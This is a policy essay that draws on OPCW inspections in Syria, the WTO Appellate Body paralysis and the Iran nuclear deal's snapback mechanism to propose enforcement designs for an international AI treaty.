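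A state might also fear a revenge inspection at one of its own military bases. Cuba had already accused the United States of breaching the Convention at Guantanamo Bay. Greengarden proposes that several governments file a request jointly so that no single one becomes the target, and he expects the Council to reject a revenge request as abusive. But rejection would take 31 votes, which he argues elsewhere in the article is highly unlikely, so managed access is probably better protection.

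The best-supported explanation is that states have had other ways to get inspectors to a site. The OPCW lists special missions in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Britain and Ukraine over the previous decade. A state that is itself the victim, as Britain was in the Salisbury poisonings of 2018, can invite inspectors. On Ukraine, the UK government's *Statement to the 110th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* reported that Kyiv had alleged more than 10,000 Russian breaches, and it asked the OPCW's staff to identify the perpetrators. By the next session the staff had offered expertise to a Ukrainian-led effort to do so, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. In March 2026 France took part in a joint request for clarification through the Council, another procedure milder than inspection on demand. OPCW's *Circulation of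 Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records that France sent a further note on 4 May, 60 days later. But these channels don't explain why the United States left its charge against Iran untested.

Each year without a request also makes the first one more dramatic. The workshop's participants would have liked one or two requests a year, so that inspections seemed normal, but they couldn't agree on how to start. A request over a trivial breach would look like an abuse, and 84 hours on site could hardly satisfy the hopes raised by a request over a serious breach.

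Several countries, including Brazil, India, Pakistan and the United States, have held practice inspections with teams of about ten people. The workshop's scenario called for 30, but the available airlines could carry only ten per flight. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what people told them. In a British exercise, the hosts confined the accuser's observer to a small room because he was gathering intelligence too eagerly, and he called a press conference to accuse them of a cover-up.

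A real inspection team might arrive late. As of May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not designated a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies inspectors could use. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously delay its response to a request.

### Syria and the route that states actually took

On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces attacked the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than 1,400 people by the American count. President Obama threatened air strikes. Russia pressed Syria, its ally, to join the Convention, which it did on 14 September, and on 27 September the OPCW Council ordered the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons. Syria declared 1,308 tonnes, and the inspectors could check only what it had declared. The last of the declared stock left the country in June 2014.

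Chlorine attacks began in Syria in spring 2014. The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission, which could establish whether someone had used chemical weapons but had no mandate to say who had used them (International Peace Institute, 2017). The UN Security Council therefore created a joint UN–OPCW body in 2015 to name those responsible. After that body blamed the Syrian government for several attacks, Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted in the Conference, where no state has a veto, to let the OPCW's staff identify perpetrators. The staff set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do this.

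| Attack | Time until investigators named the perpetrator | Time until a formal decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ghouta, August 2013 | No body had the power to do so | 37 days (Council orders destruction) |
| Talmenes, April 2014 | 2 years 4 months | 2 years 7 months (Council condemns Syria and orders more inspections) |
| Ltamenah, March 2017 | 3 years | 3 years 3 months (Council sets Syria a deadline) and 4 years 1 month (Conference suspends its rights) |
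| Khan Shaykhun, April 2017 | 7 months | None before Russia ended the joint body's mandate |
| Saraqib, February 2018 | 3 years 2 months | 3 years 3 months (the same suspension) |
| Douma, April 2018 | 4 years 10 months | 5 years 8 months (Conference recommends export controls) |

The Ltamenah case went furthest. In April 2020 the Investigation and Identification Team found that the Syrian air force had attacked the town with sarin twice and chlorine once. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) points out that Syria must either have hidden sarin from the OPCW in 2013 or made more since. On 9 July the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the places where it had made and stored the weapons. The decision passed with 29 votes, one more than the two-thirds majority it needed.

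Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Council and hold office in the organisation. The OPCW had never imposed this penalty on a member before. The Council had to set a deadline first because the treaty provides for suspension when a state fails to fix the problem in the time allowed.

About three of the four years after the first Ltamenah attack passed before the team named a perpetrator. Some of that time went on difficult investigative work in a war, but for part of it no body had a mandate to name anyone. The Council then took three months to decide. An AI treaty could save much of this time by settling in advance who identifies the violator. The quickest decision, in 2013, came under the threat of military force, and a treaty can't count on such a threat.

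The suspension did not produce a full declaration. Progress began only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 and the new authorities started to cooperate with inspectors. In January 2026, a team spent three days at a military base that held undeclared items, including 14 large storage containers, the OPCW (2026) reported. The two sides had postponed the visit in 2025 because the area wasn't safe. In May, nearly 13 years after Syria joined the treaty, a search of high-priority sites found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

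### Whether to inspect before the strikes of April 2018

On 7 April 2018 a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma. A week later the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three sites in Syria. They aimed 76 of them at the Barzah research centre near Damascus, which they linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme.

Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection instead. He reasons that if they knew enough to target the buildings, they could have given inspectors the coordinates. OPCW teams had inspected Barzah twice in 2017 and found no listed chemicals and no prohibited activity. Syria had more than five weeks' warning of the first visit, partly because it postponed the date, and the team did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria far less notice and included monitoring of the exits.

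If the three governments had filed a request on the morning of 8 April and the team had landed two days later, Syria could lawfully have delayed access until the evening of 14 April. The inspection would have ended by the morning of 18 April, and a preliminary report might have followed around 22 April, eight days after the strikes.

Greengarden considers several objections. Syria might have refused outright, which would have damaged the first challenge inspection and perhaps every later one. If the inspectors had found nothing, Assad would have claimed that they had cleared him. On the need to protect intelligence, Greengarden replies that thousands of public videos already showed the effects of the attacks. But a video of victims in Douma doesn't show where the government stored the gas, which inspectors would have needed to know. He also overstates the benefit of having an American observer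 present, because the treaty let Syria refuse one, though the inspection report would have recorded the refusal.

The war also made inspections difficult. The Fact-Finding Mission sent to investigate the attack could not enter Douma until almost a week after it arrived in Syria, because of explosives and a hostile crowd. Barzah was easier to reach, as the visits in 2017 had shown, but the evidence there might have been ambiguous. Chlorine has many lawful uses, so cylinders of it in a laboratory would have proved little unless inspectors could connect them to an attack.

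An inspection would also have served a different purpose from the strikes. The three governments wanted to punish the use of chemical weapons and deter more of it, and they didn't need to know what was at Barzah to conclude that Syria had attacked Douma. Supporters of the strikes could add that Russia had blocked punishment through the Security Council. Even so, the case for requesting a challenge inspection at Barzah is fairly strong. Scientists there said they had been making medicines and antivenom, and no challenge inspection checked this before the missiles destroyed the building. An inspection probably wouldn't have changed Assad's conduct, but it might have shown whether the allies had chosen the right target.

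### Missed destruction deadlines

The Convention also required states to destroy their declared chemical weapons by 29 April 2007. The Conference could extend this deadline to 29 April 2012 at the latest. The United States, Russia and Libya all missed that final deadline.

Russia and the United States had warned the other members that they would miss the deadline for destroying their chemical weapons. In December 2011 the Conference agreed, with only Iran voting against, that the late states would set their own target dates, report regularly on progress and host visits by other governments. It did not find them non-compliant or penalize them. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, more than 11 years late.

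Syria lost its vote for hiding chemical weapons and using them, while these states had declared theirs and were destroying them under inspection. Nobody disputed how much remained. The work was dangerous and expensive, and in the United States many people living near the stockpiles opposed incinerators. Taking away votes would not have sped up the work. Still, the two largest holders were also the most powerful members, and it's hard to know whether the Conference would have been as patient with a weak state with fewer allies.

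An automatic penalty would have suspended all three states on 30 April 2012, when American and Russian cooperation mattered most to the remaining work. An AI treaty with fixed dates for registering or surrendering chips would probably face similar delays. It could require a new schedule and closer inspection after a missed date, and reserve penalties for states that hide their chips or miss the new schedule without a good reason.

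## Rulings and appeals at the World Trade Organization

At the World Trade Organization (WTO), independent judges decide whether a member has broken the rules, whereas the OPCW leaves that decision to a vote of its member states. The WTO's 166 members accept limits on their tariffs, subsidies and other trade barriers. Governments have used its dispute procedure more than any other court or tribunal for states. *Can the WTO Dispute Settlement System Be Revived?* (Van den Bossche, 2023) counts 290 panel rulings and 148 appeal rulings between 1995 and September 2023, compared with 90 judgments from the International Court of Justice. Van den Bossche also credits the system with an excellent record of compliance, but he sat on its appeal court for ten years and is hardly a neutral source.

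Since December 2019, however, a government that loses a case has been able to stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a court that cannot hear the appeal, though nobody designed the system to work this way.

### From complaint to retaliation

The Dispute Settlement Understanding, one of the WTO's founding agreements, sets out the procedure. A government that objects to another's trade measure must first ask for consultations. If 60 days pass without a settlement, it can request a panel, normally three independent experts who serve for that case only. The request goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, a meeting of all the members, where the accused government can block it only once.

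At the end of July 2026, Brazil complained about new American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent. Folha de Pernambuco's *Tarifaço* reports that the consultation consisted of one meeting of an hour and three quarters on 25 September, at which the Brazilians asked 48 questions. Brazil requested a panel on 12 November, and the United States blocked the request on 24 November, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again at the meeting on 17 December, it will get its panel automatically, as Exame's *EUA bloqueiam na OMC pedido do Brasil contra tarifas de até 37,5%* (2026) explains. By then the duties, which affect about $9.3 billion of Brazil's yearly exports, will have been in force for about five months.

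After a panel rules, either side can appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members, three of whom hear each case. The Dispute Settlement Body then adopts the ruling by negative consensus, so it passes unless every member objects. Adoption is practically certain because the winner would have to object too. The loser gets time to comply, and a panel settles any disagreement about whether it has done so. The winner must wait for these steps before asking for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods. If the loser disputes the amount of retaliation, an arbitrator caps it at the level of the harm.

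The time limits below come from the Understanding. Most durations come from Pahis's *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (2024) and SUFE's *WTO members grant EU authorization to impose countermeasures against US*, which reproduces WTO news.

| Step | Official limit | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 60 days before a panel request | Brazil requested a panel after about three and a half months |
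| Panel | 9 months from its creation to a published report | EU against Colombia over frozen fries: 30 months from the request to the report |
| Appeal | 60 days, or 90 at most | Frozen fries: 74 days, before substitute arbitrators |
| Adoption | 60 days after a panel report, or 30 days after an appeal ruling | China against Türkiye over electric vehicles: both sides have postponed a July 2026 report to at least 17 December |
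| Time to comply | Normally no more than 15 months | Frozen fries: Colombia was still reporting changes about three years after it lost |
| Dispute over compliance | 90 days | Philippines against Thailand over cigarettes: panel reports in 2018 and 2019 on a ruling from 2011 |
| Arbitration on the amount, then retaliation | 60 days after the time to comply ends | EU against the US over olives: permission about four years after adoption of the ruling |

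A case that used every time limit in full would take about three years. But in the cigarette case, the first panel reported in November 2010, and the two governments did not agree on how to handle the remaining issues until July 2022, after 18 months of talks with a facilitator.

The penalty applies only if the losing government misses its deadline to comply, and it covers only future harm. Suppose a duty costs foreign exporters $100 million a year, the case takes three years, and the government has 15 months to comply. If the government withdraws the duty on the final day, it pays nothing, and the exporters have lost $425 million without compensation. A government can therefore profit from a breach it always meant to end. The same rule would make an AI treaty even weaker, because a state that stopped its forbidden training after losing the case would keep the model.

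### How three rules combined to stop the system

Before 1995, under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a panel ruling became binding only if all members agreed to adopt it. The losing government could therefore block the ruling, and this happened increasingly often from the early 1980s. The founders of the WTO solved this by switching to negative consensus, under which a ruling is adopted unless all members agree to reject it. Since that made even a badly reasoned ruling almost impossible to stop, they created the Appellate Body as a safeguard.

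But they kept positive consensus for appointing its members, and Article 16.4 of the Understanding bars the Dispute Settlement Body from adopting a panel report while an appeal is pending. A ruling under appeal therefore can't be adopted until three judges have completed the appeal, and appointing each judge requires the consent of every WTO member. If one member withholds its consent for long enough, any government that loses before a panel can block the ruling, as it could under GATT. The Understanding requires members to fill vacancies as they arise, but it doesn't say what happens if they don't.

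The United States has blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals court since 2017, according to RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*. The court shrank as its judges' four-year terms ended. On 11 December 2019 it had one member left and could no longer hear new appeals, though it still decided three of the 13 then pending. The last member's term expired on 30 November 2020. Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that President Biden's administration did not lift the block.

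### The American objections

Most American complaints about the Appellate Body date from the administrations of George W. Bush and Barack Obama, but only President Trump's administration was willing to paralyse the court over them. The main complaint is that the judges overreached. The Understanding forbids rulings that add to or diminish what members agreed, and the United States argues that the judges repeatedly issued such rulings, especially by restricting the duties that a country may impose on subsidised or unfairly cheap imports. In July 2025 USTR, the office that conducts American trade policy, called these limits on rulings vital to sovereignty because they prevent the country from being bound by rules that Congress never approved. At the WTO's October 2026 meeting, the American delegation identified 56 examples of overreach from 2000 to 2019.

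The other objections concern procedure. The judges often missed their 90-day deadline without the parties' consent, treated their own rulings as binding precedent, and gave opinions on questions they didn't need to settle. They also re-examined panels' findings of fact, and some kept working on cases after their terms had ended.

Defenders of the court answer most of these criticisms. Van den Bossche attributes the pressure on the court partly to larger and more complex cases, for which members didn't provide enough staff or money. Defenders justify the use of precedent on the grounds that traders and governments need to know that the same words will mean the same thing in the next case. The charge of overreach is harder to answer, but the members are partly to blame. They could hardly ever agree on new rules, so they tried to win in court what they couldn't get by negotiation, and they had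 no practical way to correct a ruling they thought was wrong. Claus-Dieter Ehlermann, the first European to sit on the court, warned in 2002 that the imbalance between a weak legislature and a successful judiciary was dangerous.

In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, led talks on the American concerns. The resulting draft was finished two months before the court lost its quorum. It stated that rulings create no precedent, that judges may address only what is necessary to resolve the dispute, and that an appeal may run past 90 days only if the parties agree. It also barred judges from reviewing what a country's own law means, and let them finish a case after their terms ended only if its hearing had already taken place.

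Van den Bossche calls the draft a good-faith compromise and notes that the United States took little part in the talks and made no specific proposals. Japan's trade ministry, METI, records the American position that lasting reform requires all members to come to terms with the court's failings. That position has some substance, since much of the draft repeated rules the judges were already supposed to follow. But four years later the United States had still not said what would satisfy it. The paper it circulated in July 2023 contained no proposals, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026).

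The frozen fries case offers some support for the charge of overreach. The WTO's anti-dumping agreement tells judges to accept a government's reading if it is one of several permissible readings. In a series of disputes over American duties, the Appellate Body had held that the text allowed only one reading, which was not the American one. The arbitrators who replaced it in the frozen fries case gave the clause more weight, for reasons that Pahis finds consistent with American arguments. So the United States probably had a point about some anti-dumping cases. But its remedy also ended guaranteed appeals in disputes that involved neither anti-dumping duties nor the United States.

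### Appeals that nobody can hear

Trade lawyers call an appeal to the empty court an "appeal into the void". Pahis catalogued the 25 panel reports issued from 2020 through 2022. Governments appealed 18 of them into the void and two to arbitrators, and did not appeal the other five. Governments had appealed at a similar rate before the crisis, but those appeals led to decisions. Where the parties had not bound themselves to arbitrate under the main substitute arrangement, one of them appealed into the void in 18 of 22 cases.

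The respondent, meaning the accused government, filed 17 of the 18 appeals. A respondent that wins has nothing to appeal, and a complainant that loses gains little from asking a court without judges to reverse the ruling. Pahis concludes that the respondent wins either way. The United States filed eight of the 18 appeals, India filed three, and Morocco, South Korea, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, the EU, Pakistan and China filed one each. Governments that deplore the lack of a working appeals court have therefore also taken advantage of it.

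If four rulings in five never take effect, a complaint has to be worth about five times as much as before to justify the same legal costs. Governments filed only about seven disputes a year from 2020 to 2022, down from an average of 24 a year over the previous quarter-century. The pandemic and wider trade tensions may explain some of the fall, and Pahis allows for several causes.

Complaints have since recovered somewhat, according to *2025 Had the Most WTO Complaints Since 2019* (2026). Some governments also accept rulings against them. By September 2023, members had adopted five of the 29 reports issued since the court lost its quorum, and two of those five went against the United States. EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal* gives more recent figures from Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general. Over two years, governments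 brought 22 new cases, let five reports pass without appeal and resolved eight other disputes themselves. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports that the WTO's legal director counted 25 appeals into the void, four of them in the past year.

Okonjo-Iweala told reporters that the "most frustrating myth" about the system is that it doesn't function (The Jakarta Post, *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform*, 2026). She is right that most of the system still works, but the number of settlements doesn't show how good they were for the side with the better case. A winner who knows that the loser can cancel the ruling has to accept less in a settlement.

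Some parties delay a ruling's adoption while they negotiate. India and Chinese Taipei have repeatedly postponed adopting a 2023 report on Indian technology tariffs, much as China and Türkiye are doing with the report on electric vehicles. As USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) explains, either side can later propose the report for adoption under negative consensus, unless the other appeals first. The delay spares the loser the embarrassment of openly defying the ruling, but the winner can't use it in the meantime.

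### The tax-credit ruling of January 2026

The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gives tax credits to clean-energy projects, with a bonus for those that use enough American steel and components. China complained in March 2024. On 30 January 2026 a panel ruled that the bonus violated the WTO's agreements on trade in goods, investment measures and subsidies, according to *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026). Under the shorter deadline for prohibited subsidies, members would have adopted the ruling within 30 days, and the United States would have had to withdraw the bonus or eventually face retaliation.

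On day 25 the United States appealed. At the same meeting it blocked, for the 95th time, a joint proposal from 130 members to start choosing judges for the Appellate Body, the court that would hear its appeal. *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports the American delegation's complaints that members had not addressed its concerns about the dispute system and that the panel had missed a chance to deal with China's own industrial policies. China praised the panel and expressed disappointment at the appeal. The EU thought the ruling showed why the system needs appeals.

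So the ruling has no legal force, and China can't get permission to retaliate. The United States didn't need to win a vote or persuade anyone that the panel had made a mistake.

Naidu concludes that the governments demanding stricter limits on other countries' subsidies have shown that they can run forbidden ones themselves without meaningful consequences. That is fair in this case, though China has also blocked a ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, after losing its complaint about American duties on solar cells. Some governments have gone back to acting on their own. In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate against a country that blocks a ruling in this way, without waiting for the WTO's permission. This brings back the risk that each side will judge its own case, which a binding procedure was supposed to prevent.

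### An appeal court among volunteers

Article 25 of the Understanding allows two governments to settle a dispute by arbitration if both agree. Nineteen WTO members, counting the EU and its states as one, used this article in April 2020 to set up a substitute court, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promised to send any appeal in a dispute among themselves to arbitrators for as long as the Appellate Body could not hear appeals.

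An MPIA appeal has to start before the panel's report reaches the stage at which a party could block it by appealing to the Appellate Body, which can no longer hear cases. After the panel gives both sides its final report, the parties suspend the panel's work and the loser files its appeal with the arbitrators. A similar agreement between Türkiye and the EU allowed 30 days for this filing, according to *Two Recent Developments in DSU Article 25 Arbitration Arrangements* (2022). Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten decide the case. Their award binds the parties without a vote by the other members, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation then apply.

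The MPIA's founders also tried to meet some of the American objections. Arbitrators may address only the points of law that the parties have raised and that the arbitrators need to settle to resolve the dispute, and they are expected to finish within 90 days. They took 74 days in the frozen fries case, one of two in which the MPIA had produced an award by March 2026. The other award, from July 2025, largely favoured the EU in a dispute over Chinese court orders that stopped patent holders from suing abroad.

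Türkiye never joined the MPIA, but in March 2022 it agreed with the EU to arbitrate any appeals in two cases between them. By then, both governments had seen the panels' confidential reports. Türkiye had lost a case about medicines, and the EU had lost part of a case about steel. If either had blocked the ruling against it by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body, the other would presumably have done the same. Türkiye appealed the medicines ruling to arbitrators and received a decision in three months. Neither side appealed the steel ruling.

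Such bargains depend on each side having something to lose. After a single ruling, the loser prefers to appeal into the void, and the winner has little to offer in return for not doing so. Pahis therefore thinks it matters that MPIA members commit themselves before they know which side of a dispute they will be on. By his count, respondents appealed only twice in the five disputes where the parties had agreed to arbitrate, under the MPIA or separately, which suggests that the commitment changes behaviour.

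With Cambodia's accession in September 2026, the MPIA has 62 members and covers 60.4 percent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The member count apparently includes each EU state separately, so it isn't comparable with the original 19. The trade share overstates the protection, because both parties to a dispute have to be members. If disputes arose in proportion to trade, about 36 percent of them would be between members ($0.604^2$). Of the 22 disputes that governments started between 2020 and 2022, 8 were between members, which is also 36 percent.

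The United States, India and Indonesia have not joined the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). In disputes with them, MPIA members can still appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges to hear the case. In October 2025 a panel ruled against EU duties on Indonesian steel. Both sides appealed to the Appellate Body the next month, although the EU is the MPIA's main promoter. The EU says it had repeatedly asked Indonesia to join the MPIA in this dispute. WTO Director-General Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala has since urged Indonesia to join.

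The MPIA also has a smaller version of the weakness that disabled the Appellate Body. Its members choose the pool of arbitrators by consensus, so one of them could hold up a new pool. None has prevented a renewal so far, and an updated pool took effect in June 2025. The members all joined because they wanted appeals to work, but the WTO's members once wanted that too, so this shared aim may not prevent a future block.

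### Reform talks up to November 2026

At nearly every meeting of the Dispute Settlement Body, Colombia now presents the proposal to start choosing Appellate Body judges, and the United States rejects it. *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the hundredth rejection came on 25 September 2026. By 24 November, when the United States also blocked Brazil's panel, it had rejected the proposal 102 times, and the proposal had 132 sponsors.

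The American delegation says that repeating an agenda item that contains no reform achieves nothing. It would rather discuss changes than restore the court "with all of its fundamental problems" (quoted in Kanth 2026, *Trade*). Colombia answers that talks about reform do not justify leaving the court empty.

Those talks have produced little. In June 2022 ministers set a goal of having a fully working system by 2024. Marco Molina, a Guatemalan diplomat, led informal negotiations for a year until his government reportedly dismissed him, and his successor's talks missed the deadline. Trade β Blog found no reported movement on dispute settlement after December 2024 and no meaningful result from the ministerial conference in Yaoundé in March 2026. Brazil's ambassador began a new round in June. *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* (McLoone, 2026) reports that the WTO's General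 Council ended a two-day meeting in October without concrete decisions on reform.

On 27 October members discussed making panel reports final. That would end appeals into the void, since members would adopt a ruling by negative consensus as soon as the panel had finished. It would also remove the safeguard against bad rulings, and panels that serve for only one case each might contradict one another. Like every other reform under discussion, the proposal needs positive consensus. Trade β Blog reports that members broadly want to keep that rule, even though it lets one member block all the others.

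### Keeping the reviewers in office

A party that can keep the reviewing body from working can block the penalty, even if the treaty gives it no vote on penalties. In the Estmark example, the order for resident inspectors stayed in force during the appeal, but under the WTO's rule the appeal would have suspended it. If Estmark had also blocked the appointment of appeal judges, the inspectors would never have arrived.

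WTO panels kept working through the crisis because they don't depend on positive consensus. If the parties can't agree on a panel's members, the director-general appoints them. An AI treaty could use the same method for its appeal judges. If governments left a seat empty for, say, 60 days, an official would fill it from a list the governments had approved when they joined. Judges could also stay in office until their successors arrived.

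If the rule were instead that a panel's ruling stands whenever the appeal court can't sit, Estmark would gain nothing from an empty court. But Norland, having won before the panel, could block appointments to keep its victory from being reviewed. Either rule gives one side a reason to want vacancies, so it is safer to make sure that the seats are filled. The court also needs secure funding and staff. A large contributor could withhold its dues and leave a full bench of judges with nobody to prepare their cases. A reserve covering several years' costs would make withholding dues less effective.

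The American grievance also shows that a treaty's members need some way to correct its judges. WTO members had no workable way to overrule an interpretation they disliked, so the United States used the only means it had, which was to block appointments to the Appellate Body. An AI treaty could let a large majority of its parties change an interpretation for future cases without reopening decided ones. This matters more for AI because a phrase such as "training run" may soon no longer describe what engineers do.

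Even so, the United States and China would probably not accept appeal judges they had no say in choosing. The treaty could let each of them strike a fixed number of names from the list. Each could then keep out a judge it distrusted, but could not keep the seat empty once it had used its strikes.

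## Penalties that take effect unless a body votes to stop them

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal contained a penalty that would take effect on a fixed day unless the UN Security Council voted to prevent it. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, and in return the Council lifted the sanctions it had adopted between 2006 and 2010. If another party complained that Iran was breaking the limits, and talks failed to settle the complaint, the old sanctions would return. This mechanism, which diplomats call the snapback, is probably the closest thing in international law to automatic enforcement of an arms agreement, although the parties are supposed to talk for up to five weeks before the final waiting period begins. Governments have tried to use it twice, and they still disagree about whether the second attempt worked.

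### Sixty-five days from complaint to sanctions

Iran made the deal with the E3/EU+3, a group made up of Britain, France, Germany, China, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Under paragraph 36, a complaint goes first to a Joint Commission of all the parties.

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission tries to settle the complaint | 15 | 15 |
| Foreign ministers, a three-member advisory board, or both consider it | 15 | 30 |
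| Joint Commission considers the board's opinion | 5 | 35 |
| Security Council votes on whether sanctions stay lifted | 30 | 65 |

Each side of the dispute appoints one member of the advisory board, and the third member is independent. The board's opinion is not binding. The commission and the ministers can each extend their own stage by consensus. After that, the complaining state alone decides whether it is satisfied and whether the breach is "significant non-performance". If it is not satisfied and considers the breach significant, it can stop keeping its side of the deal, notify the Security Council, or both, without an inspector or judge having to agree.

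Paragraph 37 and the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) govern the last 30 days. In that time, the Council must vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member submits one within ten days, the Council's president must do so. If no draft passes, six earlier resolutions apply again from midnight GMT after the thirtieth day. The complaining state can stop the process by telling the Council that the parties have resolved the issue. The sanctions don't apply retroactively to contracts that companies signed with Iran while the deal allowed such contracts.

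The procedure offered Iran much less. Iran could complain too, but at the end the Council could only restore sanctions against Iran. When the United States left the deal in May 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions, Iran's only real remedy was to stop honoring its commitments, which it began to do in 2019.

### How the rule reverses the veto

A Security Council resolution normally needs nine yes votes from the 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. A government that wants sanctions therefore has to win nine votes and persuade Russia and China not to veto them. Under the snapback, the Council instead votes on a resolution to keep sanctions on Iran lifted. Iran's supporters need nine votes to pass it, and Britain or France can veto it. Either country could therefore start the process and guarantee that sanctions returned.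 Germany, which has no veto, could also start it but would need an ally with a veto or seven members who declined to vote yes.

Russia and China accepted this rule for one country and for ten years, after which the resolution would expire. The resolution also declares that the deal sets no precedent for other states. The permanent members were applying the rule to a state without a veto. They would probably resist it if they expected to be accused themselves, as the United States and China would under an AI treaty.

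On a smaller matter, the same resolution set a default that favoured Iran. If the Joint Commission recommended a sale of nuclear equipment to Iran, the sale went ahead unless the Council voted to reject it within five working days, and any permanent member could veto the rejection.

### The American attempt of 2020

In August 2020 the United States asked the Council to extend an arms embargo on Iran that was about to end. Only the Dominican Republic voted with it, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). Russia and China voted no, and the other 11 members abstained. Six days later, on 20 August, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo claimed to start the snapback by delivering a letter to the Council's president.

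The remaining parties replied that a state that had left the deal could not use it. Statements collected by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP, 2020) show that Britain, France and Germany agreed with Iran, Russia and China on this point. The United States had a textual argument, because Resolution 2231 names it among the "JCPOA participants" (the deal's official abbreviation) and has no clause that removes a state from the list. But Washington had announced that it was ending its participation and had stopped attending the meetings. Its opponents seem to have had the better case, since otherwise a state could give up all its duties under an agreement and keep the power to end it. Iran also objected that the United States had skipped the deal's own dispute stages.

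Thirteen of the 15 Council members wrote to oppose the American move. On 25 August the Council's president, Indonesia's ambassador, said he could take no further action, so the Council never voted on a draft. The United States held that sanctions would return anyway after 30 days without a resolution, and in September it declared that they had. Secretary-General António Guterres, whose staff would have had to help set up the sanctions committee and its experts, declined to act. He wrote that it was "not for the secretary-general to proceed as if no such uncertainty exists", according to CBS News' *U.S. says Iran sanctions back on, but the world is ignoring Washington*. President Biden's administration withdrew the claim in February 2021, as Reuters' *U.S. rescinds Trump White House claim that all U.N. sanctions had been* (2021) reported.

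A penalty that takes effect without a vote still depends on other states accepting that the countdown has begun, and nobody was responsible under the deal for deciding that. An AI treaty could let an official or a judge rule within a day or two on whether a complaint is valid in form, meaning that the right kind of party filed it and completed the earlier stages.

### The invocation of August 2025

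Britain, France and Germany (the E3), which had stayed in the deal, started its dispute procedure in January 2020 because of Iran's breaches. Three weeks later the parties extended the talks indefinitely, according to a timeline by Iran Watch, which tracks Iran's weapons programmes.

Iran's nuclear programme kept growing. In a letter of August 2025, the E3 (2025) cited more than 60 reports by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, and an enriched-uranium stock over 40 times the permitted size. They had offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the inspectors, accounted for its uranium and returned to serious negotiations. On 28 August they notified the Council, specifying that each was acting individually (E3, 2025), so presumably one of them could not have stopped the countdown for the other two.

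Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, as Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) noted. The 30-day period that began on 28 August ended three weeks earlier. A new complaint made that day and using all 65 days would have run until 1 November, too late to bring any sanctions back.

The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) objected that the notification broke the deal's dispute procedure. Britain answered that the resolution required only a notification from a participant, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The British reading fits the binding wording better, because paragraph 11 of the resolution mentions only a notification, and paragraph 10 only encourages the parties to use the deal's own stages first. But paragraph 37 of the deal calls for the complaining state to describe its efforts to exhaust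 those stages. The E3 could point to their 2020 complaint, but it is unclear whether a procedure that the parties had put on hold for five years still counted.

Russia and China also argued that the E3 had broken the deal and had lost the right to invoke it. Iran compared the E3's notification to the American one. The comparison is weak because the E3 had never left the deal. Paragraph 11 also does not require the complaining state to have kept its own commitments. Still, a complaint from a state that has failed to keep them is likely to persuade fewer governments.

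On 9 September, 12 days after the notification, Iran signed an agreement in Cairo to resume cooperation with the inspectors. The deadline may have helped produce this concession. Russia and China called the agreement serious progress. France replied that Iran had still taken no concrete steps and had not disclosed the location of about 450 kilograms of its enriched uranium.

On 19 September the Council voted on the draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend Resolution 2231 by six months failed by the same count, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The 30 days ran out on the evening of 27 September, New York time. The returning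 measures include an arms embargo, limits on missile development, asset freezes, travel bans and a ban on transfers of nuclear technology, according to Massoud's *UN Security Council votes to reimpose 'snapback' sanctions on Iran* (2025).

The default decided the outcome of the vote on 19 September. The draft got only four of the nine votes it needed, so it would have failed even without a veto. If the nine opponents had instead proposed new sanctions under the ordinary rule, they would have had just enough votes, but Russia and China could have vetoed the proposal.

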